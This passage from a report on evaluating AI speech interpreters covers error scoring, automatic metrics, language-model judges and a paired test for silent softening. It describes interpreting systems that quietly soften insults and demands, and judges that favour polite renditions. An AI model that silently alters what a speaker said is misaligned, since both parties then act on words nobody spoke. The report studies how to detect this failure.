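| A shorter delay | Listener or deployer | No shorter than the delay at which the system passed its tests |
| Softening without a sign | Nobody | |
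| Turning off correction notices | Nobody | |

The deployer, such as a hospital or an employer, gets little control over fidelity settings. According to Britain's Chartered Institute of Linguists (CIOL, 2026), interpreters prioritise fidelity, users prioritise clarity, and those who commission the service prioritise efficiency. A deployer who could change every setting would probably put efficiency first, without the agreement of the speaker or the listener.

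### Which clause gives way

Keeping all the content takes time. If a doctor reads six side effects too fast for the system to keep up, the system should ask her to pause. A conference speaker who names nine suppliers won't stop for the translation, so the system may say "nine suppliers", provided the organisers have told the audience at the start that it shortens lists.

Force can conflict with manner. In some languages, a bare command to a stranger sounds much ruder than it does in English. The system may then put the tenant's "Fix it by Friday" into a more formal construction, as long as the landlord still hears an order with a deadline. If it can't keep both her exact level of politeness and the order, it should keep the order, because he will act on that.

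Outside court, too, the system should put what people say ahead of how they say it. A patient who says "the, the, the left one, no, sorry, the right one" needs the doctor to hear "right". The system can drop the repeated "the", but the self-correction is worth keeping because a patient who confuses left and right may do so again.

The system must always mark deliberate changes, but it should mark uncertainty mainly in doses, dates, negations, allergies and conditions, so that people don't learn to ignore the warnings. Corrections don't always justify interrupting a conversation. Outside a police interview, for example, the system usually has no reason to interrupt to say that a car it called blue an hour ago was green.

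A listener's settings may conflict with a speaker's interest in having her words reach the listener unchanged. The draft lets the listener bleep out the speaker's swearing but not have the AI rewrite her sentences.

The draft bans silent changes even when someone is in danger, because software can rarely tell when a lie would save a life. If a system shouldn't relay an order, it must refuse openly rather than alter the order.

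In general, content, force and attribution take priority over manner, and manner takes priority over speed and polish. None of these overrides the ban on deliberate silent changes.

### Counting errors by type and severity

The usual way for people to score a translation is Multidimensional Quality Metrics, or MQM, a framework from 2014. A bilingual rater marks each error, gives it a type, such as mistranslation or omission, and judges how severe it is. A simple scoring rule adds up the weights:

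penalty = minor errors + 5 × major errors + 25 × critical errors

Some evidence supports the weight of 5 for major errors. Ding, whose score also counts a major error as five minor ones, notes that Freitag and colleagues tried weights from 1 to 10 for major errors in machine translation, and that 5 gave the most stable ranking of systems. The weight of 25 for critical errors was chosen for this example so that one critical error outweighs several major ones.

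The table applies these weights to the six renditions of the tenant's remark, "I'm sick of this damn heater. Fix it by Friday or I stop paying rent, I guess."

| Rendition | Errors | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful | None | 0 |
| Softened | Demand becomes a request (major); anger becomes mild displeasure (major) | 10 |
| Deadline left out | Friday is missing (critical) | 25 |
| "I guess" dropped | Her plan sounds firmer (minor) | 1 |
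| Swearing bleeped | Strength of one word is unclear (minor) | 1 |
| Recast as a report | "Claims" adds doubt (major); demand becomes a claim (major) | 10 |

Some of these ratings are debatable. The softened version gets 10 because it still mentions Friday and the rent, so the landlord has the facts he needs to avoid a dispute. A rater who thought the landlord would ignore a polite request could call the lost demand critical and raise the penalty to 30. Dropping "I guess" gets a penalty of 1 if the phrase was just how she talks, but might deserve 5 if she was undecided. To settle these cases, raters need to know what the listener will do with the sentence as well as what it says, so a requirement should come with examples for each setting.

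If a buyer required only that there be no critical errors, the softened version would pass under the ratings in the table, so the ban on silent changes needs its own test.

MQM is slow and depends on skilled raters, who may disagree. In Ding's study, two raters first scored five human renditions independently. Their agreement on meaning was 0.97, where 1 is perfect, but with so few renditions the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.74 to nearly 1. For the quality of the Chinese, the interval ran from 0.27 to 0.99. Raters who work from transcripts also can't hear whether the synthetic voice sounded angry.

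### How a polite sentence scores well

Automatic measures cost much less. The best-known older one, BLEU, counts the short runs of words that a translation shares with a human reference translation. A simplified version that counts single words shows the problem:

overlap = 2 × shared words ÷ (words in the rendition + words in the reference)

The reference is the faithful rendition, which has 18 words: "I'm fed up with this damn heater. Fix it by Friday or I stop paying rent, I guess." The softened version has 20 words and shares 13 of them with the reference, so its overlap is 26 ÷ 38, or 0.68. The version without the deadline and the bleeped version both score 0.94.

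Another interpreter might say, "I've had it with this bloody heater. Get it mended by Friday or you won't see any more rent, I suppose." The landlord would hear the same ultimatum in different words, but the overlap is only 0.46. The polite version that loses the ultimatum therefore scores much higher than a faithful one, and leaving out Friday, the most harmful change, barely lowers the score.

*An Automatic Quality Metric for Evaluating Simultaneous Interpretation* (2024) reports a similar weakness in a more sophisticated measure. The measure treated all words equally, so it had trouble detecting critical omissions when most of the source had a counterpart in the output. The paper suggests giving important content words more weight, which would help with "Friday" but probably not with "could you", since neither word is important by itself.

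### Learned metrics and harmless compression

COMET and MetricX are neural networks trained to predict the scores people give to translations. They handle rewording better than metrics that match words because they compare meanings. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) gives the current MetricX scale as 0 (perfect) to 25 (worst). Both metrics have versions that need only the source and the translation, which is useful for live speech because nobody has prepared a reference translation. *Feedback as an Interface* (2026), which uses these versions, warns that evaluation by language models can be systematically biased, particularly without a reference.

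A buyer also can't tell from a single score which part of the remark is missing. The softened rendition is fluent and gets the heater, the day and the rent right, so a learned metric could well give it a good score. A particular version of the metric is easy to check by scoring the softened and faithful renditions and comparing the results.

Interpreters complain instead that condensing speech sensibly lowers their metric scores. In *Barriers to Effective Evaluation of Simultaneous Interpretation*, Wein et al. (2024) tested this on 590 sentences from Italian speeches in the European Parliament. They had a language model summarise machine translations of the sentences, then rescored the condensed versions with MetricX, on an older scale where higher is better.

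| Version of the machine translation | Average MetricX score |
|---|---|
| Original | 0.735 |
| Paraphrased | 0.759 |
| Summarised, all sentences | 0.682 |
| Summary over three-quarters of the reference's length | 0.742 |
| Summary a quarter of the reference's length or less | 0.546 |

Wein and colleagues conclude that the metric unduly punishes summarising, but their figures support a weaker claim. The lightest summaries scored about as well as the original translations on average, and a sentence cut to a quarter of its length has probably lost something. They acknowledge they couldn't guarantee that the summaries kept all the meaning. Human raters also judged that 350 of the professional interpreters' 590 renditions fell short of the full meaning, compared with 133 of the machine translations, though the missing part could be a minor detail.

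According to Ding, Pan and Seeber reported a related problem in 2026 when they compared four machine systems with professional interpreters in five target languages. The machines appeared to cover more of the source, but Pan and Seeber warned that their measure could count skilful compression as omission.

This is a good reason not to choose a system for a conference by its coverage score. It matters less in a clinic, because a doctor's short instruction contains little that an interpreter could safely drop.

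Wein and colleagues partly remedied this by training a metric further on their raters' judgments of the interpreters. Its correlation with human ratings of completeness was 0.70, compared with 0.62 for the standard metrics. Developers could try the same with ratings of force by asking bilingual listeners whether a sentence was a request, an order or a threat.

The standard metrics miss something that users care about. *Toward Machine Interpreting* (2025) cites studies in which machines matched or beat human interpreters on such metrics, although users have a worse experience with the machines. Fantinuoli calls this the "accuracy illusion" in *Bridging the Usability Gap* (2026). Lost tone may explain part of the difference, but so may delay and the machines' inability to sort out misunderstandings.

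### EviSI

*EviSI* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents an evaluator for simultaneous interpreting that tries to separate harmless condensing from real loss. A language model first lists the source's "anchors" (names, terms, quantities and times) and "events" (statements with their participants and conditions), then rates the importance of each item from 1 to 3. The evaluator uses the same list for every system under test, so no system gets an easier checklist.

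For each rendition, the model checks anchors, events, logic and fluency, accepting paraphrases and clear pronouns. It removes duplicate reports of the same error, and ordinary code computes the score:

score = 100 − anchor penalties − event penalties − logic penalties − fluency penalties

with a minimum of 0. An anchor error costs 4 × importance × loss, and an event error costs 5 × importance × loss. The loss is 0.5 for something partly conveyed, 0.8 for something missing and 1 for a contradiction.

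If the model gives "Friday" the highest importance, the rendition loses 4 × 3 × 0.8 = 9.6 points for leaving it out and 12 for changing it to "Monday." The tenant's softened demand is harder to score because all the anchors are present. If the model counts "Could you fix it?" as a valid way of conveying the event, the rendition scores 100. If it rates the demand as only partly conveyed and of the highest importance, the rendition loses 5 × 3 × 0.5 = 7.5 points and scores 92.5. That is still higher than the 90.4 for the missing deadline, and neither score looks alarming. The method has no separate category for force or manner, and Yan and colleagues point out that text can't be used to assess voice or intonation.

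Yan and colleagues compared EviSI with professional interpreters' ratings of six commercial systems translating between English and Chinese. For English into Chinese, EviSI put the better-rated system first in all 15 possible pairs. For Chinese into English it did so in 11, which gives a rank correlation of (11 − 4) ÷ 15 = 0.47, the same as BLEU's. When the systems were ranked separately within each set of recordings, EviSI's average correlations were 0.71 and 0.47, compared with 0.41 and 0.33 for the best of the older metrics. But on one set, EviSI's ranking had almost no relation to the human one, and a version of COMET did far better.

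EviSI was much less useful for judging individual renditions. Its correlations with the human scores were 0.44 and 0.43, not clearly better than COMET's. The recordings were also internal, and there was no independent test set. So a hospital might use EviSI to shortlist products, but shouldn't rely on it to decide whether a particular patient got the right instruction.

### Other language-model judges

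Other language-model judges show a similar pattern. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, 2025) reports that large models ranked translation systems well, while older metrics that use a human reference did better on individual segments. Finding errors accurately remained difficult. The next year's task (WMT, 2026) made judging translations in context a primary focus, which could help with remarks like "I won't be around".

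*Speech-to-speech assessment vs text-based assessment of simultaneous interpreting* (Wang and Wang, 2025) found that language models couldn't assess interpreting directly from the audio. When the models worked from transcripts, their scores correlated with human ratings at 0.66. BLASER, a metric that compares the speech itself, reached 0.63. Together, the two approaches accounted for about 47% of the variation in the human scores.

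A judge may also share the faults of the system it is judging. If its training favored polite language, it might rate a softened insult as an improvement. It will probably do better when asked a narrow question, such as "Is this an order or a request?", than when asked for an overall score. In the study by Zahraei and colleagues, a judge that sorted summaries into eight described types agreed closely with people. Developers should still have bilingual people check a sample of its decisions that includes many insults.

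### Translating back and asking questions

Back-translation puts the rendition back into the original language so that someone who doesn't know the other language can compare it with the source. It would catch a missing Friday and probably "Could you fix it?" But two errors can cancel out. If a literal translation of "I'm sick of this heater" leads the landlord to think the heater has made her ill, a second literal translation may restore the original words, and the tester will see nothing wrong. The second translation can also add an error that makes a good rendition look bad.

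A question-answering check tests what a listener could learn from the rendition. A tester writes questions about the source, and a person or a model answers them using only the rendition. For the tenant's remark, the questions might be:

- When does the landlord have to fix the heater?
- What happens if he doesn't?
- Is she asking him or telling him?
- How angry is she?
- How certain is she about the rent?

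The softened rendition passes the first two questions and fails the next two. A tester who wrote only factual questions would give it full marks. Testers therefore need to write questions about force and manner for every item before they see any renditions.

### Does fidelity depend on the situation?

Downie and Moorkens argue that automatic metrics alone can't measure the quality of interpreting. In their view, all such metrics define quality as a relation between the source and the rendition, which leaves out whether the interpreting served its purpose for the people present. They accept using metrics to compare automatic systems and as one part of a broader assessment.

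Downie and Moorkens support this with cases where researchers judged similar behaviour differently. In one study of church services, interpreters added linking words, which the researcher said helped the congregation follow. Another researcher, studying other services, counted similar additions as errors. Downie and Moorkens also cite a study in which people attending an event described interpreters in general as uninvolved conduits, but wanted the interpreter at that event to explain cultural terms and clear up misunderstandings.

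This is convincing about the quality of a service, but a fidelity requirement is narrower. It concerns the relation between what the speaker said and what the listener heard, so comparing the two is the right approach. However, the common metrics compare the wrong features or combine them into one number. The situation affects how severe an omission is, but not whether it occurred. A lost list item is minor at a conference and may be critical at a pharmacy, and it is missing in both cases.

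Buyers also cannot replace these comparisons with satisfaction surveys. Downie and Moorkens mention a study of translation apps in medical consultations in which patients were much more satisfied than the medical professionals. Patients may have been glad to be understood at all, and they had no way of knowing what the app had left out.

### A paired test for silent softening

A system that softens insults will look fine on a test set without insults. If it does badly on a test set full of them, that might be because slang is hard to translate. A better test uses pairs of utterances that differ only in offensiveness, such as:

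- "Move your van by six or I'm calling the police."
- "Move your fucking van by six or I'm calling the police."

The same actor records both in the same tone. The system translates each one in a fresh session, and bilingual raters judge whether the rendition keeps the content, force and strength of the source. The measure adapts the faithfulness gap that Zahraei and colleagues used for true and false claims:

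softening gap = share of faithful renditions of neutral speech − share of faithful renditions of offensive speech

The table shows invented results for 300 pairs.

| Rendition | Neutral version | Offensive version |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful | 285 | 225 |
| Softened without a sign | 3 | 54 |
| Bleeped or refused, with a notice | 0 | 12 |
| Other error | 12 | 9 |
| Total | 300 | 300 |

The system was faithful to 95% of the neutral utterances and 75% of the offensive ones, so the gap is 20 percentage points. Silent softening rose from 1% to 18%, which accounts for most of the gap. Another system could have the same gap but announce every bleep and refusal, so testers should publish the whole table and not only the gap.

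Because the utterances come in pairs, McNemar's test can check whether the gap is due to chance. Suppose the system was faithful to only the neutral version in 66 pairs and to only the offensive version in 6. The difference, 60 out of 300, is the 20-point gap. If offensiveness made no difference, those 72 pairs would split about evenly. A split of 66 to 6 is far too uneven for that, and the 95% confidence interval for the gap is roughly 15 to 25 points. Zahraei and colleagues applied this test to their own pairs. Even their smallest gap, which came from a split of 70 to 35, had less than one chance in a thousand of arising by luck.

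The gap alone doesn't show why the system failed. Speech recognisers may mishear swear words, and some insults have no good equivalent. A third version with harmless slang, such as "Move your knackered van", helps separate these causes. If the system translates "knackered" well but still drops "fucking", difficulty with slang is less likely to be the cause. The recogniser's transcript, if there is one, shows whether the system lost the word before translation.

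A second set of pairs should use the same words spoken in a calm voice and a furious one, to test whether the translation conveys the anger. Raters may themselves be reluctant to approve obscene translations, so they should rate how offensive the source and the translation each sound without seeing the two side by side.

The same design can also detect other silent changes. Testers can compare how the system handles a true claim and a false one, a criticism of its developer and a criticism of a rival company, or a complaint in a standard accent and the same complaint in a regional one.

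### Why a clean test may not be enough

An average can hide the most serious errors. Under the weights used for the heater, 50 trivial errors add up to 50 points, and so do two errors that could each put a patient in hospital. A hospital would much rather have the 50 trivial errors, so critical errors need their own count and limit.

Counting them takes a large test because they are rare. Suppose a company tries its system on 300 utterances and finds no critical errors. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of getting 300 clean results in a row is (1 − *p*)<sup>300</sup>. The highest rate that the test can't rule out at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

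(1 − *p*)<sup>300</sup> = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 0.01

So the company can say only that the rate is probably below about 1%. If a hospital's tablets translate 2,000 utterances a day, a 1% rate would mean 20 critical errors daily. The true rate could be far lower, but the test doesn't show that.

For a test with no errors, a useful shortcut is to divide 3 by the number of trials.

| Trials without a critical error | Highest plausible rate | Errors a day at that rate, in 2,000 utterances |
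|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 20 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 2 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.2 |

The hospital would produce 30,000 utterances in 15 days, but somebody would have to check them all. It takes less work to concentrate on sentences where a critical error is likely, such as those with a dose or a negation. The result then applies only to those sentences, so the hospital also needs a smaller random sample of the rest.

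The calculation assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use. Three hundred recordings of one actor in a quiet room don't show how the system performs with a frightened patient and a passing trolley. Ten sentences repeated 30 times each don't count as 300 independent trials.

Each language also needs its own results. If earbuds support 54 languages, a test of 300 utterances divided evenly among them would include only five or six in each. Even if six Khmer utterances had no critical errors, the true rate of critical errors in Khmer could still be more than one in three. A company that can't afford enough trials in Khmer should say so on the box or leave the language out.
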